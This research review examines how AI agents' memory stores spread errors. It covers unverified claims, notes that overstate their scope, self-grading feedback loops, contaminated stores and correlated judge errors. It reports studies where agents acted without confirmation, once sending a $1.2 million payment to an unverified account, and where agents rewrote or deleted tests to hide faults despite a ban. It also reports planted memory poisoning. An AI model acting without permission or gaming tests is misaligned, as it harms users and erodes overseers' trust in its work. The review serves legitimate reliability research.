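Kwon tried two kinds of warning. One was a passive tag after the value, noting that nobody had verified it. The other was an instruction not to trust the value and to escalate any decision that depended on it. The table gives results for the access agent, first with a false memory and then with a correct one.

| Model | Wrong grants, no warning | Wrong grants, tag | Wrong grants, distrust | Needless escalations, tag | Needless escalations, distrust |
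|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tag had no effect on two of the models, and the models it did affect also escalated many requests they should have decided. Similar wording had prevented nearly every wrong grant when it was part of the claim itself, as in "recorded but never verified". Kwon concludes that agents tend to ignore a label beside a confident statement but respond when the statement itself is tentative.

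All the decisions depended on Alice's clearance, so the distrust instruction made the agents escalate every one, even when the memory was correct. This prevented every wrong grant. Escalating every time may be acceptable for a rare, dangerous action, but an agent that always does so gains nothing from having a memory.

A second source worked much better than a warning. Kwon gave three models a staff directory that listed Alice's true clearance and told them to check the memory against it. The models made every decision correctly and escalated none. The directory added evidence about Alice, whereas a warning can only lower the weight of the existing entry. But the directory was correct by design, and the prompt described it as authoritative. If someone had filled it in from the same mistaken message, it would have shared the memory's evidence root and confirmed the error.

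Changing the producer's instructions also helped. When Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge or attribution, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were originally confident. But preserving the wording helps only if the applier takes it into account. With the plain store and no tag, Sonnet stopped granting access wrongly, but the other four models still granted 72% of requests.

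All of these percentages come from small sets of invented scenarios. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, so repeated trials provide little evidence of how often such errors happen in practice. But the gap between confident and hedged claims mostly persisted when the wording test was rerun with more randomness.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether labelled fields help an entry's qualifications survive later compression. Each of 60 claims appeared in two forms, one with its source and certainty in labelled fields and the other with the same information in brackets. A model then compressed the claim and seven unrelated notes into 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. With Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30% of the labelled entries and 14% of the bracketed ones. With Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56% and 41%.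 A repeat on 60 new claims, with the prediction registered in advance, again found a gap of about 16 points with Haiku.

Making the bracketed note longer did not help. Labels also worked poorly when sources disagreed, as when the sales team named Helsinki and the account plan listed Berlin, because there was only one field for the source. And an agent that mistakes a rumor for a fact will fill in the certainty field wrongly. Fuller records of where a finding came from, covered in "Tracing findings to their sources and counting the sources", can at least show what information the producer had.

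### Decisions with the wrong name on them

Sometimes an entry names the wrong source. *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) describes finding a line much like "Phil decided I need to do it this way" while reading an agent's reasoning at work. Philip Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had apparently recorded its own choice in a shared document as Ward's. Ward corrected the agent, which then fixed the document, but similar things have happened a few times since Ward began working this way.

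This is one person's account from memory, and Ward did not test whether the name was the reason later agents did not question the decision. It is still an unusually clear case of self-citation, because later agents received an earlier agent's conclusion as if it were a human instruction.

Under laboratory conditions, models confuse their own words with a user's. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on a series of word pairs. For some pairs the researchers supplied both words, and for others the model generated the second. When asked immediately, the models always recognized their own words. When asked after the whole series, without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, where guessing would have given 50%. They attributed most of the words they had generated to the user.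 Several of these models are small, none is recent, and recalling single words is very different from recording a decision, but the errors were in the same direction as in Ward's case.

Models may also give a claim more weight when it carries a human name. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which models deferred more readily to an earlier answer when it was labeled "human expert". This is compatible with the Alice experiments, where the bare claim had already led the models to grant everything an administrator could have, so a more impressive source could not have raised the rate.

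### From one chore to a standing rule

A finding can be true, stated with justified confidence and correctly attributed, and still mislead an agent that applies it too widely. Time is one limit that entries often lose. In *Manufactured Confidence*, some conversations mentioned that Alice was an administrator and later that she had lost the role. Both products, mem0 and LangMem, then recorded her as a viewer, and the agent made no wrong grants. When the change happened outside the conversation, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. LangMem's entry dated the promotion "last week", which means little to an agent reading it months later. A word-for-word copy would have been just as out of date, so only a fresh check could have caught the change.

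Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied loss of scope in more detail. Let $H$ be the history of an interaction, $m$ the note an agent writes about it, and $\mathrm{sc}$ the set of situations that each one covers. The note is too broad if it covers situations that the history does not:

$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose acting without asking is right for one kind of task and harmful for every other kind. An agent does no harm if it follows a note that limits this advice to the first kind. If the note omits that limit and only 30% of later tasks are of the first kind, the agent acts harmfully on the other 70%, even though the advice was correct for the task that produced it.

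In the main experiment, a user asked an agent to do a minor chore, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. Liang and colleagues then gave the same model a serious task in which a quick look would reveal a reason to ask first. The table shows how often each Claude model went ahead without asking on everyday tasks, such as arranging care visits or handling benefits, when it had either the agent's own note or a full transcript of the original chore.

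| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

One of Sonnet 4.6's notes began "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The note came from a single deletion. With it, the agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts. Without it, the agent raised the problem every time.

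A model rated 599 such notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others, and judged 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. Narrower notes were only slightly safer. Those in the three lowest levels led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. Transcripts also led to unsafe actions, although a transcript cannot be broader than the conversation it records. An agent can therefore lose the scope of an instruction when it reads an entry as well as when it writes one, so checking the text of the notes would miss part of the problem.

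The same thing happened with technical lessons. Liang and colleagues gave agents ten sessions in which the code was correct and a software test was out of date, so updating the test was the right fix. The agents then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code had a serious fault, such as giving an unknown user an administrator's rights. Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 3% of attempts without memory and in 82% with its own notes. When it had transcripts of the same sessions instead of notes, the rate was under 1%. Fable 5 hid the fault in only 5% of attempts with notes, though it also refused to finish many of the sessions.

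On a separate benchmark, the tests contradicted the specification and the instructions forbade changing the tests. Notes from the same ten repairs raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%. In one run, Sonnet 5 cited "10 recorded instances" of the pattern in its notes, dismissed the ban as boilerplate, and deleted the part of the test it could not pass. The ten instances were real, but the researchers had built them all to the same design, so they were no evidence about the new task.

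Notes about a user's feelings also affected judgments of their work. After a user asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. After a user complained about overly lenient feedback, Opus 4.7 found nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

Liang and colleagues deliberately chose later tasks outside the scope of the notes and loaded every note automatically, so these rates do not show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer a rough indication in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. They collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model that compared the runs attributed 70 of the failures to a wrong lesson and 41 to a valid lesson applied outside its scope. It found no link to memory in 171,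 and attributed the rest to agents misusing a valid lesson or overlooking a better one.

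## How a wrong finding gains strength through reuse

A wrong lesson can do damage beyond the tasks it spoils, because the agent also relies on it when writing new findings, as it did in its second note about the stale cache. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop with a mathematical model simple enough to work through by hand.

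### How much the feedback adds

In this write-back model, the agent solves a task with the help of retrieved findings and writes a new one. A judge, often the same language model, grades the new finding without knowing the correct answer, and the agent trusts whatever passes. Let $p$ be the share of trusted findings that are wrong. The agent's error rate rises with it:

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$$

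Here $e_0$ is the error rate when none of the trusted findings is wrong, and $\kappa$ (kappa) measures how much wrong findings raise that rate. If $\kappa$ is 0.38, an agent whose trusted findings are all wrong makes 38 more errors per 100 tasks than one whose findings are all right.

The judge passes wrong findings with probability $\ell$, its leniency, and correct findings with probability $s$, its sensitivity. The share of newly trusted findings that are wrong is therefore

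$$q(p) = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

Suppose the agent gets 30% of tasks wrong with a clean knowledge base, and the judge passes 40% of wrong findings and 90% of correct ones. If wrong findings had no effect on later work, then out of 100 tasks, the judge would pass 12 of the 30 wrong findings and 63 of the 70 correct ones. Of the 75 trusted findings, 12 would be wrong, so even this lenient judge would cut the share of errors from 30% to 16%.

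Now let $\kappa$ be 0.38. With 16% of its findings wrong, the agent's error rate rises to about 36%. Out of the next 100 tasks, the judge passes on average 14.4 wrong findings and 57.5 correct ones, so 20% of the new findings are wrong. These raise the error rate again, and in the next round 21% of new findings are wrong. Each increase is about a quarter of the one before, so the share of wrong findings settles at about 22%. At that point new findings are wrong as often as those already in the knowledge base, and the agent gets 38% of its tasks wrong instead of 30%.

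A stricter judge reduces both the errors that get in at the start and the amount that feedback adds to them:

| Leniency | Wrong without feedback | Wrong with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 10% |
| 40% | 16% | 22% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |

The middle row is realistic for agents that grade themselves, since it lies within the range that Asadolahi and colleagues measured on factual questions.

The outcome can be much worse if the agent depends heavily on its notes. With $\kappa$ at 0.75 and leniency back at 40%, a knowledge base that starts out less than 80% wrong settles at 40% wrong, but one that starts above 80% becomes entirely wrong. Above a $\kappa$ of about 0.79, every knowledge base becomes entirely wrong. This can only happen if the agent fails every task when all its findings are wrong. If it still solves some tasks, it keeps adding correct findings.

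### More retrieval and more trust

A finding's influence depends on how often the agent retrieves it and how readily the agent follows it. An undeserved good grade can increase both. Asadolahi and colleagues write the total increase in the influence of wrong findings as a product:

$$A = A_{\text{ret}} \times A_{\text{tr}}, \qquad 1 \le A_{\text{ret}} \le e^{b/T}, \qquad A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}$$

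$A_{\text{ret}}$ is the increase from retrieval and $A_{\text{tr}}$ the increase from trust. A wrong finding deserves a grade of 0 and gets $b$ instead. $T$ is small when retrieval strongly favors high grades, and $\tau$ (tau) is how readily the agent follows a finding with a given grade. (The $e$ in the upper limit is the mathematical constant, not the error rate.)

For example, suppose a knowledge base holds 100 equally relevant findings, 20 of them wrong, and its search is seven times as likely to return a finding graded correct as one graded wrong. If the judge grades accurately, wrong findings make up about 3% of what the agent retrieves. If the judge marks all the wrong findings as correct, they make up 20%, nearly six times as much.

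Many agents retrieve the most similar past tasks without considering their grades. $A_{\text{ret}}$ is then 1, and an undeserved good grade doesn't make a wrong finding turn up more often. But the agent may still see the grade when it reads the finding. If it follows 40% of the findings marked correct and 10% of those marked wrong, an undeserved good grade makes it four times as likely to follow a wrong finding once retrieved.

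Hiding the grades might not close this second channel, because confident wording can have the same effect, as it did in Kwon's experiments. So when an agent stores a guess as a plain fact, the wording works like a good grade.

*MemDoctor* (2026) found that planting wrong values in an agent's memory raised failures by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered entry. When the researchers asked the language model to find the fault without telling it that the answer was wrong, it detected none in two thirds of these cases. When they did tell it, it mostly attributed the error to its own answering step, because the entry seemed to support the answer.

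### The write-back model and a database agent

Asadolahi and colleagues tested the write-back model on an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. For each of 1,534 questions, the agent retrieved the four most similar past attempts, along with the grades it had given them. Because retrieval depended on similarity alone, only the trust channel could operate.

The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four attempts was a trusted error, and 61% wrong when all four were. From the full results, the researchers estimated $\kappa$ at 0.38. With leniency at 76% and sensitivity at 90%, the formula predicts that 45% of trusted findings will be wrong, or 28% if feedback is left out. The actual share was 42%.

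The 28% baseline is probably too low, so this is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks. The baseline assumes the 32% error rate, which comes from questions whose neighbors the agent had mostly handled well, and those questions may be easier. An identical agent with no memory got 47.6% of all the questions wrong. If the same judge had graded that agent's answers equally leniently, about 43% of the answers the judge passed would have been wrong, even without feedback.

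The estimate of $\kappa$ has a similar problem. The agent tends to get similar questions wrong for the same reasons, so a wrong neighbor may be a sign of a hard question rather than the cause of the error. $\kappa$ is also positive within each of the simple, moderate and challenging groups, so differences between these groups alone can't explain it. But $\kappa$ rises to 0.44 when calculated from the eight nearest past attempts, even though the agent saw only four.

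A separate experiment gives better evidence that misplaced trust does harm. The researchers lowered the grades of past attempts that showed signs of failure, such as a query that returned nothing, and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two runs, so wrong findings with good grades had lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Even before this change, the agent did slightly better than the one without memory, which scored 52.4%.

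### A store that only grows

The write-back model has one typical outcome at the values measured for this agent. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found two very different outcomes in a simpler setting, where an agent adds every answer to its store and nobody deletes anything.

Each run uses one invented fact, such as a figure for a fictional company called Baldrix Holdings. In the main experiment, the store begins with ten records, nine of which have one wrong digit in the figure. At each step, the agent retrieves eight records at random, answers a plain question about the figure, and adds its answer to the store. It has no other information about the company and gets no warning about errors in the prompt. After 150 steps, the store holds 160 records, of which at most 159 can be false because the original true record remains.

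Two runs with Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, ended very differently, although seven of the first eight retrieved records were false in both. In one run, Gemma still gave the true figure and went on to do so in 148 of the 150 steps, and the store ended up 7% false. In the other, it gave the false figure and never gave the true one, and the store ended up 99% false.

Chen and colleagues ran this experiment 220 times, with five open models on 44 invented facts each. In 173 runs, more than half the records were false at the end, which the researchers call capture. In another 39, less than a third were false, and only eight runs fell in between. The average was 79% false, but only 18 runs came within ten percentage points of it.

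The average was even more misleading in a set of 20 Gemma runs that began with only one false record in ten. Half of those runs ended in capture and half recovered. At the end, the stores were 46% false on average, but no run ended between 31% and 51%. Some knowledge bases were nearly clean and others were mostly false, so a developer who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that all of them were about half false.

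### The copy function

The explanation is what Chen and colleagues call the copy function, the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a given number of the eight retrieved records are false. The table shows this probability for three of the models.

| Model | 4 of 8 false | 6 of 8 false | 7 of 8 false | 8 of 8 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% |
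| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% |

The more false records the agent retrieves, the more likely it is to write another, and the same goes for true ones. This pushes runs toward mostly false or mostly true records. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the language model with a random process that produced a false answer 30% of the time, whatever was in the store. With this replacement, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range, where few runs with the language model had ended.

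When six of the eight records were false, Gemma still gave the true answer 90% of the time. This is odd because the company is invented, so Gemma had no other way to know the figure. Most of those cases probably come from runs that were already recovering, in which Gemma had been answering correctly for a while. The copy function may therefore reflect other features of a run besides the number of false records retrieved.

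It still predicts quite well how often each model's runs end in capture, as long as the researchers measure it on enough facts. When they measured it on half of the 44 facts and predicted the other half, the error was seven or eight percentage points. When they measured it on only three facts, they predicted capture in 9% of Gemma's runs, but the actual rate was 68%.

The copy function also gives a threshold for whether a small error will spread. Suppose a small share $f$ of the records is false. A draw of eight then includes one false record with a probability of about $8f$. If the agent copies a lone false record with probability $c$, it writes a new false one with probability $8fc$. The false share grows if new records are false more often than existing ones:

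$$8fc > f, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \tfrac{1}{8}$$

Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, with ten runs per fact. Each store began with one false record in ten. The threshold correctly predicted the direction of change in 353 of the 360 runs.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the false share fell in more than 90% of the runs, so always predicting a fall would have done nearly as well. The researchers also took $c$ from the same run whose direction they were predicting, so a developer could not have made the forecast before the run. The test does show that the threshold isn't limited to invented facts.

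Models are somewhat less likely to repeat a falsehood when they know the answer. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. With invented facts, they always repeated the falsehood.

Chen and colleagues expected stronger models to avoid capture in most runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended in capture in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, a combined rate of 0.850. Both models are now well behind the best ones. Each store also began with ten records about a fictional company, nine of them false, so it was sensible for the models to repeat the majority figure. But it would be a mistake to treat the 150th repetition as stronger evidence than the original nine records.

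Even when a store of this kind is badly contaminated and scores are low, it still contains correct information. With 90% of the records false, Gemma answered correctly in 19% of single attempts. When the researchers drew eight separate sets of records for each question, at least one of the eight answers was right for 63% of the questions. However, a user who gets eight conflicting answers has no easy way to tell which one is right.

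### Early checks, consistency gates and labels

Chen and colleagues also tried several ways to prevent capture. To simulate checking a finding against outside evidence, they wrote the true figure into the store at 15 of the 150 steps under each of three schedules.

| When the checks came | Capture with 15 checks | Capture with 45 checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 7% |
| Spread evenly | 33% | 20% |
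| At the end | 40% | 47% |

The rate was 47% without any checks, so 45 checks at the end achieved nothing. Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Adding fifteen true records at the start, when 9 of the store's 10 records are false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding the same fifteen to a store of 145 lowers the false share by only about a tenth of its previous value.

Early checks also come before the store has converged on one figure. In 12 of the first 15 runs without checks, the direction of change after two steps already matched the final outcome. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for why this happens so soon. They proposed one but found that it failed.

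The percentages in the table are rough, because each comes from only 15 runs on three invented facts. On the 44 facts tested later, the capture rate without checks was 79% instead of 47%. The order of the schedules is more reliable, because it was the same for all five models and held again with 45 checks on those 44 facts.

A consistency gate admits a new answer only if it agrees with the majority of the retrieved records, so it can do harm when most records are already false. The gate helped or made no difference for all five models when one record in ten was false at the start, but it helped none of them when nine in ten were false. In a further test with three models, the stores ended up 73%, 75% and 93% false without the gate, and all three ended up 99% false with it. The gate rejected the true answers that would otherwise have let some stores recover.

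This gate turns self-citation into an admission rule, since it tests each new answer against what the agent has mostly said before. It is also about the simplest gate possible. Chen and colleagues note that their result may not apply to practical systems, which also weigh other signals.

Labels showing where each record came from had no consistent effect. The researchers expected them to reduce capture in mostly false stores, but they did so for only two of the five models. The labels cut the copying rate from 80% to 22% in one model and raised it from 31% to 58% in another. They helped when the researchers made them match the truth. In all five models, scrambled labels produced results closer to those of deliberately misleading labels than to those of accurate ones.

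The Gemma runs suggest why a label such as "written by the agent" helped so little. The agent had written nearly all the records in both stores, but the records were true in one store and false in the other. Such a label can help a reader avoid counting one piece of evidence many times, but even that would not have helped here, because nine of the ten original records were false.

Chen and colleagues also replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the agent's own previous answer. In stores that began with mostly true records, this helped or made no difference for four of the five models, though that result did not hold for one of the three facts. In stores that began with mostly false records, it had no clear effect.

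### Changing the retrieval rule

All of these results depend on drawing records at random, which few real agents do. When the researchers instead retrieved the eight records most similar to the question, capture fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began with one false record in ten, but rose from 93% to 100% for stores that began with nine in ten.

In a preliminary check, the similarity search returned the same eight records at every step. The agent kept adding answers but almost never read them, so the store stayed close to its initial contents. Random retrieval therefore overstates the danger for a knowledge base that starts mostly correct and slightly understates it for one that starts mostly wrong. This experiment covered only two models, with ten facts each.

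The search could not favor the true record, because the records differed only in one digit of the figure and the question did not contain the figure. The search also ran on the same question 150 times. An agent with varied tasks will retrieve different notes for each, including some of its recent ones, so its retrieval may fall somewhere between the two rules. When the researchers fixed some of the eight records and drew the rest at random, capture rates also fell between those of the two rules.

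### Fresh observations and deployed systems

Chen's agents got outside information only from the planted checks, whereas a working agent keeps seeing test results and error messages. These can correct a wrong finding, but they don't always. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly placed it in the bathroom and said that an empty pot contained an unknown substance. When the agent observed that it was in the kitchen and the pot was empty, it corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot. That claim survived several more observations of the empty pot, and the location later became wrong again. The researchers picked this run afterwards as an illustration, so it shows that errors can persist in this way but not how often they do.

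Correcting the answer the user sees may also leave the cause of the error in place. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors carried over from one turn of a conversation to the next mainly through what the system wrote to memory. Repairing the memory reduced error more than repairing only the path through later questions and feedback, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining error. Deleting a bad note may not be enough either, because an agent can derive the same rule again from runs the note influenced (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, 2026).

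Neither the write-back model nor the experiments with growing stores show how often deployed agents enter such loops. The database agent kept every attempt indefinitely and relied only on its own grades. Chen's agents answered the same question repeatedly, and nobody corrected their stores. Expiry dates and user corrections could weaken the loop considerably, but nobody has measured by how much.

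To apply the write-back model to a real system, a developer would have to check a sample of the system's findings against correct answers, then vary which findings the agent sees to estimate $\kappa$. For growing stores, Chen and colleagues propose repeating their experiment inside a deployed memory system to see whether runs still end near one extreme or the other. They have not yet done so, and they say this measurement would most change what their paper is evidence about.

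## Judging findings with errors that differ from the producer's

In the write-back model, how many wrong findings an agent comes to trust depends largely on how lenient the judge is. Asadolahi and colleagues found that a judge that looked up outside evidence helped a great deal. Using a different model as the judge helped only slightly, even with the strongest one they tried, which came from another vendor.

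The researchers first measured how leniently models grade themselves. Each model answered factual questions and then marked its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4-mini 54%, and the larger GPT-5.4 41%. These percentages can't be used to rank the models because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for each one.

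The more lenient a judge is, the less its approval can count as evidence. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, derives that the likelihood ratio of an approval is at most one divided by the judge's leniency, since a judge can at best approve every right answer. The ratio is therefore at most 3.2 when Haiku approves its own answer and at most 1.9 when GPT-5.4-mini does. The database agent from the previous section approved 90% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.2. At that ratio, an approval raises the probability that a claim is right from 50% to 54%.

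### What a separate judge must supply

Let $U$ be 1 if a finding is right and 0 if it is wrong. The producer's bias, $b$, is the agent's own grade minus $U$, and the judge's error, $\nu$ (nu), is the judge's score minus $U$. Asadolahi and colleagues' Error-Independence Assumption requires that a judge's scores track the truth and that its errors be uncorrelated with the producer's bias. Both conditions are necessary, because a judge that guesses at random adds no information, and a judge that is usually right but shares the agent's blind spots will approve the same wrong findings the agent did.

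To see how much a judge can help, suppose a developer moves every stored grade part of the way toward the judge's score. Split the judge's error into a part that follows the agent's bias and a part, $\eta$ (eta), that does not:

$$\nu = \beta b + \eta$$

If the developer moves the grades by the best possible fraction, the variance of the bias falls by

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

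$\mathrm{Var}(b)$ measures how unevenly the agent inflates its grades. Uneven inflation changes how the findings rank, whereas adding the same amount to every grade would not.

If both variances are 1 and $\beta$ is 0, the best adjustment is to move halfway toward the judge's score, which removes half of the inflation, measured this way. If $\beta$ is 0.8 instead, the best adjustment removes only 0.04/1.04, or about 4%. If $\beta$ is 1, moving toward the judge's score removes no inflation and only adds noise.

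The comparison slightly exaggerates the disadvantage of the judge with a $\beta$ of 0.8, because that judge also makes larger errors overall. If both judges have a total error variance of 1, the judge with a $\beta$ of 0.8 removes 10%, still only a fifth of what the independent judge removes.

The formula also shows that a negative correlation can be better than zero. With a $\beta$ of −1, the judge is harshest where the agent is most lenient, and it removes 80% of the inflation. Asadolahi and colleagues ask for a correlation near zero, which would rule out such a judge, though nobody seems to have found one.

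Rescaling the agent's grades cannot replace a judge. If a correct finding and a wrong one both have a grade of 1, any rule based only on the grade will give the same result for both.

### Seven judges and one knowledge base

Asadolahi and colleagues compared judges on 300 findings from the Haiku agent. Two of the judges were Haiku itself. One answered the questions again to check whether its answers stayed the same, and the other was told to attack the answers. Three more judges were OpenAI models of increasing size, and a panel averaged their scores. The last judge retrieved outside evidence before scoring. The researchers used each judge's scores only to lower grades.

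The gain in the table is the rise in the correlation between the stored grades and the truth, which started at 0.22.

| Judge | Correlation of its errors with the agent's bias | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Haiku, told to attack | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
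| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Judge with retrieval | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

Correcting the grades with the true answers would have gained 0.75, so the judge with retrieval came fairly close to the maximum. The larger GPT models tracked the truth better, but their errors also followed Haiku's bias more closely than the smallest model's did. When Haiku answered again, its errors were almost unrelated to its earlier bias, but its scores contained very little information.

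The panel did badly because averaging cancels only the errors that its members do not share. The errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, so by the effective-number formula they counted as about 1.2 independent judges. The shared errors seem to be the ones that follow Haiku's bias, since the panel's errors followed it slightly more closely than those of any single member. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to find the best way to combine the three judges' scores, the combined scores correlated at only 0.42 with the truth, and their errors still correlated at 0.30 with the bias.

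When the three judges agreed unanimously, they were right only 21% of the time. That partly reflects how bad this knowledge base was. The agent had approved 144 of the 300 findings, and only 15 of those were correct. (It had therefore passed at least 45% of its wrong answers here, well above the 31% quoted earlier, so leniency can vary a good deal even for one model.)

Only 15 findings were correct, and the judge with retrieval lowered 123 grades without lowering any of theirs. A random choice of 123 grades included about 13 of those 15, and lowering them reduced the correlation with the truth by 0.16. So the gain came from choosing the right findings to demote. But these were factual questions, whose answers a judge can often look up, so they are close to the best case for retrieval.

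### LUCID and the database agent

A judge usually cannot look up the right database query for a new question. Asadolahi and colleagues therefore built LUCID, which checks the database agent's past attempts for signs of failure without access to the correct answer. It flags an attempt if the query crashed, timed out, gave different results on identical runs, or returned nothing when the question called for an answer. It also flags a query that filtered on a name missing from the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from an earlier task. LUCID then changes the flagged attempt's grade from right to wrong and leaves its content unchanged.

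About 90% of the flagged attempts really were wrong, compared with about 46% of all attempts. LUCID overlooks many wrong attempts, but an overlooked attempt only stays as it was, whereas a false flag discredits a good one. If lowering the grade of a wrong attempt gains $g$ on average and lowering that of a good one costs $h$, flagging pays as long as the share of flags that are right exceeds

$$\frac{h}{g+h}$$

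When the gain and the cost are equal, the threshold is one half.

LUCID raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%, as described in the previous section, where the agent without memory scored 52.4%. That is roughly 44 more correct answers out of 1,534, and the agent still failed on 43% of the questions. There were only two runs, with improvements of 1.9 and 3.9 percentage points. Still, memory raised accuracy by 4.5 points with LUCID and only 1.6 without it. The researchers measured how often LUCID's flags were right, but they did not measure whether its errors are independent of the agent's. They inferred this because LUCID reads program behavior rather than asking a model.

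### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors on a much larger scale, in multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% from guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So although all the models in this section are now behind the best ones, newer judges will not necessarily make more independent errors.

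Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had given the same one.

The overlap can be even larger in a narrow field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared training is probably not the whole explanation, since some wrong options are tempting and an answer key can contain mistakes. Whatever the cause, a second model is less likely to catch an error that it also makes. A model's confidence may not reveal these errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are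 They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though there were only about a dozen such answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

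Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed about many items, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But on a separate test with fixed answers, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges. Keeping only the best judge from each family did not help. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not help either, and it made their errors more alike.

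On the main test, the panel's vote scored about four and a half points above its members' average of 67.5%, which is the score to expect from a judge picked at random. A developer without correct answers cannot tell which judge is best, so a small panel gives some protection against choosing a bad one. But nine approvals from this panel are much weaker evidence than nine independent approvals would be.

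### Why a different family may gain so little

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, offer a simple explanation for why changing the model family often disappoints. If two judges accept false claims with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then the probability that both accept a false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

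Suppose each judge accepts 30% of false claims, about the same as Haiku. In the study's main comparison, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. By the formula, replacing a same-family pair with a pair from different families would reduce the share of false claims that both judges accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. Using a same-family pair in which each judge accepts only 25% of false claims would reduce it to 13.0%.

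The measured benefit was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one classifier, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the other, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%. The models from outside the family were slightly less accurate on average, which hid some of the benefit, but correcting for this changed little.

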